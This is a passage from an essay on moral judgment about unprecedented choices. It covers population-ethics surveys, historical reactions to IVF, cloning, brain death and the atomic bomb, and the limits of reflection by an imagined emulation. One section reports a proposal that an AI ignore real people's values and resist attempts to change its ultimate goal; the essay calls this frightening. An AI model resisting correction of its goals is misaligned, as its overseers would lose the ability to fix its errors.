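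These answers are hard to reconcile with the 76 percent. If adding a happy person and adding an unhappy person cancel out, then a world filled with equal numbers of each is no better or worse than an empty one. Yet the first group thought such a world clearly shouldn't exist. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a change to a population differently from a finished population. Different people took part in each experiment, so this conflict doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 Population ethical*, has only weak confidence in the finding about adding people and expects the answers to depend on which populations people can choose from.

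Fewer than 2 percent of participants in one of these experiments said that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know, although they could choose either response. The rest thought they had an answer, but that is poor evidence that their values determine one.

### Adding misery to raise the average

People care about the average as well as the total. They strongly preferred a population of 4,000 people at a happiness of 60 to one of 6,000 at 40, although total happiness is the same in both. Fewer than half realized that the totals were equal, but people who got all the arithmetic right had the same preference, so miscalculation alone doesn't explain it.

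In another experiment, the small population was 1,000 people at a welfare level of 100. Participants leaned towards 100,000 people at 90 over this group, were about evenly divided over 100,000 at 70, and preferred the thousand to 100,000 at 50. They still preferred the thousand to a billion people at 50. The experiment didn't include Emma's million minds at a welfare level of 1, but Caviola and colleagues expect that people would reject such a population however large it was.

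A preference for higher average happiness can lead people to favor a population with more suffering. Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable, with a population of the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. Participants tended to call the second population better because its average is higher (−95 instead of −100), even though the only change is that a thousand more people are in agony. When asked in general terms about creating unhappy people who were less unhappy than the average, the same participants said it was bad. About 35 percent of them contradicted themselves in this way.

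No morally relevant difference seems to explain that contradiction. Disbelief doesn't explain it well either. The researchers excluded 67 people who refused to accept that lives below zero aren't worth living, but the results looked the same when all the excluded participants were put back. Caviola and colleagues suspect that people answer an easier question instead, which is how good this mixture of feelings would be in a single life. For one person, a life spent partly at −90 is better than a life spent entirely at −100, but it is a mistake to judge two thousand people as if they were one person.

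The answers as a whole fit no simple theory. On the version with added lives at ±90, 17 percent of people gave the strongest answer in favor of the average, 16 percent gave the strongest answer in favor of the total, and the rest were somewhere between. A mixed theory could allow for that, but not for people preferring more torment in the concrete case while condemning it in the abstract.

### Insensitivity to scale

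*Scope insensitivity* is the tendency to neglect the size of a problem when judging it. In a 1992 study, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In a 2006 study, people preferred saving 225 out of 300 lives to saving 230 out of 900, so they gave up five lives for a better percentage. The 2006 result is plainly a bias, and it shrinks when people stop to think. It is less clear that the bird result is one, because each group saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with, and some people may have answered a different question, such as what they would normally give to a bird charity.

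Caviola and colleagues let people compare sizes directly. Participants chose between two civilizations that would last for millions of years, one of them ten times as large as the other. A score of 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilization and 7 is a strong preference for the larger:

| Everyone's life is | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
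| Happy | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Neutral | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Unhappy | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The scores in all three rows keep falling from left to right. If people were merely insensitive to differences between large numbers, the scores on the right would move towards 4, which means no preference. The scores for happy lives fall below 4, so people preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. People seem to dislike huge civilizations regardless of how the inhabitants feel. The median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million people.

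Disbelief probably explains much of this. The instructions said the civilizations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation. The researchers excluded 38 people who admitted afterwards that they hadn't assumed this, and several others mentioned crowding in their comments. If Emma knew that her minds would never be short of room, she might not share the dislike. But some people may sincerely think a civilization can be big enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* points out that the average preferences about size resemble views that some philosophers have defended.

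The median ideal size for an *unhappy* civilization was 100 people, though zero would seem the obvious answer. Perhaps participants wanted humanity to continue even in misery.

### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Parfit invented a way to test how much people care about the far future. He compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Almost all readers will rank them from best to worst in that order, so he asked which step down is bigger. Someone who counts only the deaths should choose the first step, while someone who thinks mainly about the future that extinction would prevent should choose the second, and so regard extinction as uniquely bad. Parfit chose the second but predicted that most people would choose the first.

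Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, ran this test with 80 percent of people dying in the lesser catastrophe, so that recovery would be believable. The first step then costs four times as many lives as the second. They put the question only to people who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order, which was most of them. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

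| Version | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Basic story | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants get a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. The changes to the story moved their answers a long way, but not all for the same reason.

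No humans are killed in the zebra and sterility versions. This difference is relevant because it removes most of the immediate harm and leaves the loss of the species, so extinction should stand out more to people who care about both. The evidence from the sterility version is weak, though, since the increase from 19 to 29 percent among Americans could have been chance.

The best evidence of a bias is the effect of reminding participants that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, whereas extinction would leave no future at all. Participants could have worked this out from the basic story. Yet the reminder more than doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, so many people who did not receive it had apparently overlooked something they would have considered important. Participants may instead have taken "please remember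 to consider" as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

The utopia version adds new facts by guaranteeing a very long future without wars, crime or sadness, even after the lesser catastrophe. Changing one's answer in response is reasonable, because there is more to lose. The guarantee also addresses doubts about whether the future would be good. In a separate group, participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and the worse they expected it to be, the less bad they found extinction. About 22 percent of that group didn't think extinction was bad at all. But the utopia version also said that extinction would mean the loss of all human knowledge and culture, so some participants may have been responding to that loss rather than to trillions of people never being born.

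People may care a lot about humanity continuing and rather little about how many humans there are. This might explain why the public can regard the loss of a wonderful future as the greater disaster, yet want a happy civilization to be no bigger than a large city. If so, an emulation that filled the galaxy with as many happy minds as possible would create far more of them than most people want.

### Answers that cost nothing

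Caviola and colleagues paid many of their participants between 35 and 45 cents to judge which worlds should exist, and nothing happened as a result of the answers. In 2011 the philosopher Basil Smith raised this lack of consequences as an objection to the experience machine studies, because people who imagine a fantastic choice don't have the feelings they would have if they faced it. The reply in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that this is an advantage, since people without strong feelings judge more rationally. That may be true if the aim is to find out what makes a life good, but it doesn't help predict what someone would do when actually faced with the machine, as Emma would be.

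People require more happiness to offset suffering when they imagine creating a world than when they only evaluate one. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, Caviola and colleagues also asked people how many happy lives per unhappy one they would need before they would push a button to create a new world. The average was about 100, compared with about three when people only had to say whether the world was better than nothing. Caviola and colleagues caution that differences in wording may account for some of this gap. But the gap also makes sense, because someone who pushes the button, unlike someone who only evaluates a world, is responsible for the people who suffer. Emma would be responsible in the same way for the minds she created, so surveys that ask only which world is better probably overstate how much suffering people would accept in her place.

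Some evidence links people's answers about imaginary situations to their real conduct. Schubert and colleagues gave their extinction question to people who regarded reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited most of these people through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Of the 28 who read the basic story and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. This judgment may have drawn them to the cause, or they may have picked it up from people they met through it.

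Whether a result carries over to Emma depends on its cause. She could inspect an experience machine and measure how crowded her computers were, so answers that participants gave because they disbelieved the scenario are weak evidence of what she would decide. Biases are more likely to carry over. If people cling to an imaginary life after reading one paragraph about it, Emma will presumably cling harder to one she has lived. She would also never have some of the facts that these stories supply. Schubert and colleagues could promise their participants a future with no wars, crimes or sadness, but Emma would have to allocate the galaxy without knowing whether that future would come.

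## How people judged earlier technologies without precedent

Unlike surveys about imaginary galaxies, some technologies have forced people to make new moral choices with real consequences. Polls, committee reports and minutes record what people thought at first. Comparing these early judgments with those of later generations, who had more experience to judge from, is an imperfect test of how well people judge something new, because the later judgments may be the mistaken ones. A change of opinion therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone corrected an error.

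### The first test-tube baby

In vitro fertilization (IVF) means combining an egg and sperm in a dish and placing the embryo in a womb. The British researchers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe spent years trying to make it work. A University of Cambridge history says that the American bioethicist Leon Kass called such work a slippery slope towards growing babies entirely in laboratories, and that radical feminists feared men would use it to control reproduction. According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". In the 1970s the US government suspended funding for the research.

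Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born on July 25, 1978. Ten days later, Gallup began interviewing 2,684 Americans. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 60 percent favored IVF and 28 percent opposed it, and that 53 percent said they would use it if they couldn't otherwise have a child.

Reason describes the public's response to IVF as revulsion giving way to approval. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* argues that the public approved of IVF from the start, and that commentators rewrite this history to suggest people will get used to cloning and designer babies too. The two polls can't settle this disagreement because they asked different questions. Gallup offered a reason with each answer, either that IVF was "not natural" or that it would help childless couples. Someone could easily have thought that IVF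 was against God's will and still wanted childless couples to have it.

Australian polls show a clearer trend. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001. So most of the support existed within a few years of the first IVF birth, and later experience added only a little.

Doctors had debated early on whether IVF could produce a normal baby, and the birth of healthy children settled that factual question. Experience has done much less to settle what people owe to an embryo outside the body, a question nobody had needed to answer before. In Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* (2024), 82 percent called IVF morally acceptable, but only 49 percent said the same about destroying leftover frozen embryos, and 43 percent disagreed. Clinics commonly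 create more embryos than they transfer, so many people accept IVF but not one of its usual results.

### Kass's defense of repugnance

In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell, and the possibility of human cloning repelled many people. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, argued that they should trust the feeling:

1. Revulsion isn't an argument, and people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though not always for the better.
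2. In crucial cases, however, revulsion expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. No argument is adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest or eating human flesh, and this doesn't make the horror suspect.
3. Widespread revulsion is therefore evidence that something is wrong, and anyone who calls it timidity or superstition has the burden of proof.

Kass also argued that cloning would confuse the child's identity, turn having children into manufacturing, and give the cloners despotic power over the person they made.

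The usual reply to Kass is that people once felt the same revulsion at IVF and got over it. Kass allows that revulsion can fade, so he needs a way to tell the crucial cases from the rest. Incest and cannibalism don't provide one, because societies have known about both for thousands of years and revulsion at them draws on the experience Greene says an instinct needs. Societies have no such experience with cloning. Kass denies that cloning repels people because it is new, but it is hard to see how he could know.

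The reply has a weakness too, because a feeling can fade without having been wrong. Kass thinks films, jokes and IVF itself had "softened up" the public. He can call repugnance wisdom if it lasts, and say that people have become coarser if it fades. His opponents can just as easily say that people haven't got used to the idea yet in the first case, and that they have seen their mistake in the second. A poll alone can't show which explanation is right.

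Polls show that repugnance doesn't always fade. Gallup found that 7 percent of Americans considered human cloning morally acceptable in 2001, 16 percent in 2018 and 9 percent in May 2026. Acceptance of animal cloning, which scientists have practiced for decades, fell from 31 to 27 percent between 2001 and 2026. In a February 2001 Time/CNN poll reported by Gallup, almost seven in ten Americans said human cloning was against God's will. Most Americans had said the same about test-tube babies in 1969, so that reaction was a poor predictor of what people would eventually accept. But human cloning has had no equivalent of Louise Brown, the first test-tube baby, and a healthy cloned child might have changed more minds than 25 years of discussion.

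A friend gave Kass a challenge much like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. The friend asked whether Kass would defend asexual reproduction as natural if humans had always reproduced that way and someone then invented sex. Kass answered that there could have been no human life without sexual reproduction. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether being natural counts in a practice's favor.

Kass's argument about the first attempt is stronger. The scientists who made Dolly transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb. Trying this with humans would mean experimenting on a child who couldn't consent, so he concludes that "we cannot even get to know whether human cloning is feasible" by ethical means. The same objection applied to IVF before 1978, and Louise Brown's good health doesn't show that the risk was acceptable when her doctors took it. It would also apply to Emma, because the first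 mind she created with a new set of motives would be a person and might suffer if she had made a mistake.

### Patients with a heartbeat and no working brain

Until the 1950s, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity all stopped within minutes of each other. The mechanical ventilator changed this, and doctors began to see patients whose hearts beat but whose brains would never work again. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) quotes a neurologist recalling such patients in 1955: "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII what to do. He left the definition of death to doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his answer.

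Courts initially kept to the old definition of death. In a 1958 Arkansas case, a car crash killed a man immediately and left his wife in a coma for 17 days. Someone argued that the couple had died at the same moment, since she never regained consciousness. The court refused to hear evidence for this, because "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

Ten years later a Harvard Medical School committee of 13, mostly doctors, proposed a different answer in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). If a patient didn't respond to anything, move, breathe unaided or show reflexes, and nothing had changed 24 hours later, doctors should declare the patient dead and then turn off the ventilator. They first had to rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs as causes. The committee gave two reasons for a new definition. The condition was a burden on patients, their families and hospitals, and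 the old definition caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

Neither is a reason to think that the patients are dead. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) uses letters and drafts to show that the committee never agreed on whether they were. One neurologist, Robert Schwab, urged the chairman, Henry Beecher, not to redefine death at all. The transplant surgeon Joseph Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" in his copy and wrote "death". The published report described an organ that had permanently stopped working as dead "for all practical purposes". The Harvard ethicist Robert Truog told the Harvard Gazette that it isn't entirely intuitive that a permanently unconscious person is dead.

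The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous* reports that philosophers and theologians were attacking the committee by January 1971. Some later critics claimed that its real aim was to supply transplant surgeons with organs. De Georgia thinks this is too simple. Schwab had already pronounced a patient with a beating heart dead in 1954, well before surgeons wanted such patients' organs. Murray wrote to Beecher that the dying patient and the need for organs were separate problems, but he also asked whether society could do without the organs it was burying. So the question of whether a patient with a beating heart could be dead arose independently of transplants, but at least one of the people answering it had an interest in the answer.

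The committee kept the rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead by changing who counted as dead. Emma's rule against killing people has the same loophole, but the committee had some protection against abusing it. It advised that doctors involved in a transplant shouldn't declare the donor dead, and it published its proposal for courts, legislatures and hostile philosophers to examine.

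The medical prediction was largely accurate. De Georgia describes a later study of 187 patients who were in a coma, couldn't breathe unaided and had no detectable electrical activity in the brain. The hearts of 185 stopped, and the two survivors had taken drugs. The concept has been less successful. In a 1970s survey of more than 400 neurologists, 15 percent still insisted on the traditional definition. British doctors looked only at the brainstem, so the same patient could be considered dead in Britain but alive in the United States. Doctors had been using the new definition for years before an American presidential commission gave a fuller justification in 1981, arguing that a dead body has lost the ability to organize and regulate itself.

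The argument over organ transplants continues. In *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, Stein (2026) reports on new guidelines for retrieving organs while keeping blood flowing through them, a method that troubles some bioethicists. In *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death*, Smith (2026) objects that surgeons would be causing the donor's death, which is supposed to occur before they retrieve the organs.

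### Deciding to use the atomic bomb

The choice about the first nuclear weapons was faster and more secret. In April 1945, Groves (1945) predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb would help win the war, and that continued American leadership would make the country much safer and peace much more likely. Henry Stimson set up the Interim Committee the next month. The Nuclear Museum's description of the committee's official job covers wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and laws, but not whether to use the bomb.

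On May 31 the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the group discussed this over lunch and rejected it. They worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that the shock of a surprise attack would be lost. The group preferred to strike without warning at a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

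Some scientists on the project objected in the Franck Report. The committee's Science Panel (1945) answered on June 16 that the bomb's first use should promote good international relations, but that scientists had a duty to help save American lives. It recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand. According to Atomic Archive, the committee confirmed its plan for a surprise attack on June 21, after three weeks of deliberation. Ralph Bard, a committee member, had second thoughts within days of the final report. Stimson personally removed Kyoto from the target list because of its religious and cultural importance.

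The recorded objections to a demonstration of the atomic bomb were all practical. They may well have been correct, but they addressed whether a demonstration would work, not whether it was permissible to destroy workers' homes to create a shock. Air forces had been bombing cities for years, so the committee could treat the bomb as a larger version of a familiar weapon. American opinion of the bombings later became less favorable. In polls, 85 percent approved of them in August 1945, and 56 percent considered them justified in 2015.

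Biologists were more cautious about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. Governments later relaxed their rules as the experiments continued without the feared accidents. This is a good example of people correcting an exaggerated fear, but it is weak evidence about moral judgment because the organizers had limited the meeting largely to safety and left out moral questions such as altering human genes.

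### How technology changes moral concepts

Philosophers call the influence of technology and morality on each other *technomoral change*. Tsjalling Swierstra and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people normally follow moral routines without thinking about them. When a new technology disturbs a routine, people argue about it and sometimes settle into a new one. For example, the contraceptive pill disturbed routines about chastity.

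Nickel and colleagues think this leaves out why some changes cause turmoil and others don't. People can change routines without turmoil, as they do when they move to another country, and a technology that nobody has used yet can upset them without changing any routine. Nickel and colleagues attribute the turmoil to moral uncertainty, in which people don't know which values or concepts fit their situation. The doctors in the 1950s didn't know what they owed a patient because they didn't know whether he was dead, not because they were choosing between moral theories.

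*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology changes moral beliefs. A technology can add options, make a decision easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people expect of each other, shift power between them, or change how they see a situation. One technology can have several of these effects. Mobile phones, for instance, gave people a way to stay in touch and took away their excuse for being out of reach.

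Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) add in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* that concepts affect what people conclude about a new option. Ventilators made it possible to keep a body functioning, but the concept of brain death made it seem permissible to turn them off or to take the organs. The idea of reproductive autonomy encouraged people to see IVF as a matter of rights. Old concepts can also slow moral change, which might partly explain how the Interim Committee treated the atomic bomb.

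This research helps explain why opinions changed but doesn't show that they improved. Danaher and Sætra say they are describing what societies believe about right and wrong, not what is right and wrong.

### Correction, habituation or interest

People may come to accept a technology because they realize they were wrong about it, get used to it, or benefit from it. Timing can help separate these explanations. Americans approved of IVF within two weeks of the first birth, too soon for many to have become used to it. Acceptance grew more slowly in Australia, which fits all three explanations. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* attributes the growth in American acceptance of IVF partly to people getting used to doctors manipulating embryos.

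Opinion can also turn against something familiar. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026) found that acceptance of birth control had dropped to a record low of 83 percent. Few people had probably learned new facts about contraception that year, so a shift in opinion may not correct an earlier mistake.

IVF itself also shaped some of the opinions of the people who later judged it. Over a million children had been born through IVF by 2003, and their parents could hardly wish that nobody had invented it. They are in much the same position as Pettigrew's Deborah, whose love for her child would make her glad of a bad decision. An opponent from 1969 who joined the debate today would also have to argue against a "right" that earlier opponents had never heard of. But growing up in a world without IVF shaped the opinions of people in 1969 too. Circumstances shape everyone's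 opinions, so their influence alone can't disqualify a judge.

A better test is whether later judges can point to a mistake that the earlier ones would have recognized. People who opposed IVF only because they expected the babies to be deformed would have to admit they were wrong, but nothing since 1978 has refuted the objection that IVF destroys embryos, and people who opposed it for that reason may only be outnumbered. Danaher and Hopster (2022), in *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, describe eight ways of responding to the likelihood that later people will judge differently, but don't endorse any of them.

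### The cases missing from the record

The best-known stories of people losing their repugnance are about technologies still in use, which makes early revulsion look less reliable than it was. Suppose 100 new technologies repel people, and 50 of them are harmful. Society eventually abandons 40 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Of the 50 still in use, 40 are harmless. A historian who looked only at those 50 would conclude that revulsion is wrong 80 percent of the time, when it was wrong half the time.

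Banning a technology also prevents people from gathering evidence that might have shown the ban was a mistake. If human cloning is harmless, nobody will find out while it remains banned. The worst outcomes could be missing from the historical record too, since a large nuclear war might have left few historians to record that people had misjudged the bomb.

Experts have also welcomed some technologies and later rejected them. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz won a Nobel Prize in 1949 for developing lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the brain to relieve mental illness. It often made patients calmer by damaging their ability to care about things, and doctors could easily mistake this calm for a cure. They had largely abandoned the operation by the 1970s.

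### What Emma would lack

History gives some reason for optimism about how people adapt to new technologies. People found workable rules for IVF and brain death before they agreed on what an embryo or a dead person is. Their first reactions mixed predictions, which they could later check against experience, with objections to the act itself, which have often lasted. Early horror is therefore a poor reason for a permanent ban, though it is a good reason to find out exactly what people fear.

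Adaptation required time and other people, however. Nine years passed between the Harris poll and Louise Brown's birth, and 14 between Schwab's patient and the Harvard report. Clinics could change their methods after each birth, and hospitals could revise their tests. Outsiders could also object, and courts, voters and legislatures could act on their objections.

The decision to drop the atomic bomb is closer to Emma's situation, because a small group made it quickly and in secret, and nobody could undo it for the people of Hiroshima. Even that group had to deal with dissenting scientists, a president and an ally, Britain, whose agreement on July 4 is recorded in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945). Emma could fill a galaxy with minds without asking anybody, unless she had given other people the power to stop her.

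## Whether more reflection, or more copies reflecting, would help

Even with nobody to stop her, Emma wouldn't have to act on her first reaction. She could think about a galaxy for a thousand years before touching it, restore an earlier saved version of herself if her thinking went wrong, and ask a thousand copies of herself to check her answer. No human ruler has had these advantages, and they are the main reason to hope that an emulation would choose better than its biological original. How much they would help depends on which mistakes reflection removes.

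### Prompting people to think harder

Thinking again doesn't always change an answer. In an example from *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, someone who reconsiders how much money to give may decide that the first amount was fine, or that they can afford much more. Some philosophers nevertheless expect reflection to improve people's judgments about thought experiments, and complain that surveys record only hasty answers.

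Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (*On Second Thought*, 2021) tested whether more reflection changes people's judgments, in five experiments with 1,803 participants. In one case, a woman reads the time off a clot that broke days ago but happens to show the right time. Participants said whether she knows what time it is, and most philosophers would say she doesn't. Some participants had to wait 40 seconds before answering. Others expected double pay for the right answer, expected to have to justify their answer, or first solved a math puzzle meant to get them thinking analytically. A control group just answered.

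Encouraging people to reflect hardly changed their answers. Kneer and colleagues count two changes in 18 comparisons with a control group, both about the clock and both away from the philosophers' view. Only the change caused by the promise of money was statistically clear, and in an earlier experiment the same promise had seemed to push people toward that view. People who chose to take longer answered much like everyone else.

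These were weak prompts, though. Participants earned 20 to 50 cents, so doubling their pay added very little. The experiments could also have missed small effects, and the cases were about knowledge and the meaning of names, not morality. Machery was on the team, and his argument against thought experiments would be undermined if a little reflection fixed people's judgments. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman got a similar result with moral cases, where a forced delay didn't shrink the order effects.

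Instructions have sometimes changed moral judgments. Kneer and colleagues mention a 2003 experiment by the psychologist David Pizarro and others about people who cause the harm they intended, but in an unlikely way. For instance, a man shoots at his rival and misses, but the noise startles the rival into a fatal fall. People usually blame him less than if the bullet had hit. When Pizarro's team asked participants for their "most rational, objective judgment", this difference largely disappeared. If the way the harm happens shouldn't matter, their judgments seem to have become more consistent. But participants may only have reported the standard they thought a rational person would use.

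According to Daily Nous, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius argued in 2013 that skeptics had tested the wrong kind of reflection. She said their studies mostly concern analyzing one's reasons, whereas the kind that matters is fitting one's values and needs into a coherent whole. People don't do that in a 40-second task that pays 20 cents. The experiments therefore show that a little extra effort achieves little, but they don't show what Emma could do in a thousand years.

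### When argument changes people's views

Longer exposure to arguments can change moral opinions. In an experiment that Schwitzgebel published with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer in 2020, more than a thousand university students discussed either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity in class. Afterwards 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second. The share of the first group's campus food purchases that contained meat also fell, from 52 to 45 percent.

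In a *deliberative poll*, organizers survey a representative group, give its members balanced briefings and several days of moderated discussion, and survey them again. At a 2019 event with 523 American voters, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country fell from about 80 percent to about 40.

It is harder to say whether people's answers became more consistent or only different. The students' purchases changed in the same direction as their opinions, which is a kind of consistency, but nobody checked whether an equally good course defending meat would have reversed both changes. In 2013 the political theorist Christian List and colleagues found that deliberative polls left participants closer to ranking the options along one shared scale, such as from left-wing to right-wing. This makes majority votes less likely to form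 a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It provides little evidence about whether any one participant would give the same answer to a reworded question.

Discussion helps most when people disagree at the start and somebody can demonstrate the right answer. In a 1998 study, 9 percent of students working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle about cards, compared with 75 percent of small groups. But Emma's copies would start with the same opinion, and nobody can demonstrate the right use of a galaxy the way one can demonstrate which cards to turn over.

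### Testing one person against herself

Software allows a much better test of whether a judgment is stable. A psychologist who shows someone both wordings of a case can't make them forget the first, but Emma could save her state, start two copies from the same file, and show each copy only one wording.

Suppose she wants to know whether she may stop Dai's evolved creatures. She could vary the label on the button ("pause" or "terminate"), which of two cases comes first, and whether the copy imagines the event from the creatures' point of view or from outside. That makes eight versions, and 125 copies could judge each. If 90 percent approved of "pause" and 30 percent approved of "terminate", while the other changes made no difference, she would know that the label was changing her judgment, and her evidence would be better than any human has had about their own mind.

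The copies would have to differ, however. If the software contains no randomness, a thousand copies with the same starting state and the same input will all give the same answer. Emma would have to start some from a file saved when she was tired and others from one saved after good news.

The test would also cost $40 million for a thousand copies thinking for an hour, at $40,000 an hour for each emulation. Each copy would be a person, so Emma would have to decide one of the questions she was hoping to answer, which is what she would owe the copies when the hour was over.

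If she finds a disagreement, taking the average isn't a neutral way to resolve it, because the result depends on which versions she wrote. If seven of the eight had dwelt on the creatures' deaths, the average would lean towards keeping them alive. It seems wiser to treat a large disagreement as a reason to stop and look for the cause.

### Why more copies soon stop helping

Averaging many people's guesses works well when their errors are unrelated, because some guess too high and others too low. Emma's copies share an upbringing, a temperament and every blind spot she had when she made them, so many of their errors will be in the same direction.

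Suppose each copy scores an option, and its error has a variance of σ² (variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean). Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' errors. The variance of the average of N copies adds up N variances and N(N − 1) shared terms, then divides by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term vanishes but ρ stays. The table gives the share of the original variance that remains:

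| Number of copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 80.0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging the judgments of a thousand copies leaves about 80 percent of a single copy's error variance, which makes the typical error only about 11 percent smaller. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the first ten copies. Emma would do better to ask a stranger. If the stranger's errors were as large as hers but unrelated to them, averaging the two opinions would leave 50 percent of the variance. Even if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would leave 75 percent, which is less than any number of copies would leave.

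Nobody has measured ρ for emulations, but 0.8 is plausible. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants gave the same verdict on a dilemma 86 percent of the time when asked again a week later. If opinion on a dilemma is evenly split, this amounts to a correlation of 0.72 between a person's two answers. Some of the changes were probably slips, which would have lowered the correlation. If one answer is right for everybody, the errors have the same correlation as the answers. The formula is optimistic because it treats errors as scattered around the right answer. Averaging would not reduce a bias that all humans share, whether the answers came from strangers or copies.

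Emma could make her copies' errors less correlated by sending them to live different lives for fifty years, with different friends and books. But their values would also diverge, and by the end it might be unclear why they should speak for her.

### Dai's sheltered advisers

Another proposal is to improve the conditions in which people reflect. In 2018 Dai suggested that an AI should take its goals from idealized humans, who could be emulations in a safe, familiar environment with all their basic needs met. The AI would still learn a lot from real people, since what they want is usually good evidence of what the idealized humans would want. But according to Shah's Alignment Newsletter, if the two groups' values began to differ, the AI should ignore the real people's "corrupted" values.

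Dai wanted the AI to do this from the start rather than wait for real people to begin contradicting each other, because they might all go wrong in the same direction. For the same reason, Dai wanted it to resist attempts by real people to change its ultimate goal. That resistance is frightening if the sheltered group is mistaken, or if the AI has misjudged what they would say, because nobody outside could correct the error.

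Shah objected that sheltered people would lack relevant experience. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners, but he quickly changed his mind after he let people waterboard him. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but he learned something from undergoing it that no description had taught him. Shah also pointed out that the real world would be a distributional shift for people who had only lived in comfort.

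The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that idealized people can choose their experiences. If being waterboarded would improve their views, they can choose it, and unlike real people they aren't limited by what is possible or affordable. Dai added that idealized people could wait until they were ready, whereas real people have strange situations forced on them whether or not they are ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection.

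Some of the problem remains. Shah noted that a comfortable adviser might decline to be waterboarded even when the experience matters for deciding what to do to somebody else. Christiano conceded that idealizing people can also distort them. They may conclude that they are living in a simulation and behave differently, or they may look after themselves instead of the people they are supposed to represent. A pleasant, familiar town only controls how fast strange questions arrive. Someone living there eventually has to think about a galaxy with a mind shaped by ordinary life.

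### Waiting before irreversible steps

The philosophers Will MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should hold a *long reflection*, a period of perhaps centuries in which people make themselves safe and then work out what to do before taking any step they can't reverse. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming for a particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses could also lock in errors that people can't yet see.

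By taking time to reflect, people would lose only a small share of the galaxies they could eventually use. As the universe expands, galaxies move out of reach, and Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion each year. Over a thousand years of reflection, the loss would be about one part in five million. If that reflection made the eventual use of the galaxies even a millionth better, the gain would be five times the loss.

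The more immediate drawbacks of waiting are harder to dismiss. People would suffer and die during those centuries from problems that bolder action might have solved. The economist Robin Hanson has objected that a long reflection would need a powerful world government to stop anyone from acting early, and that such a government might never give up its power. Emma could enforce the delay alone, but everyone else would then depend on her willingness to end it.

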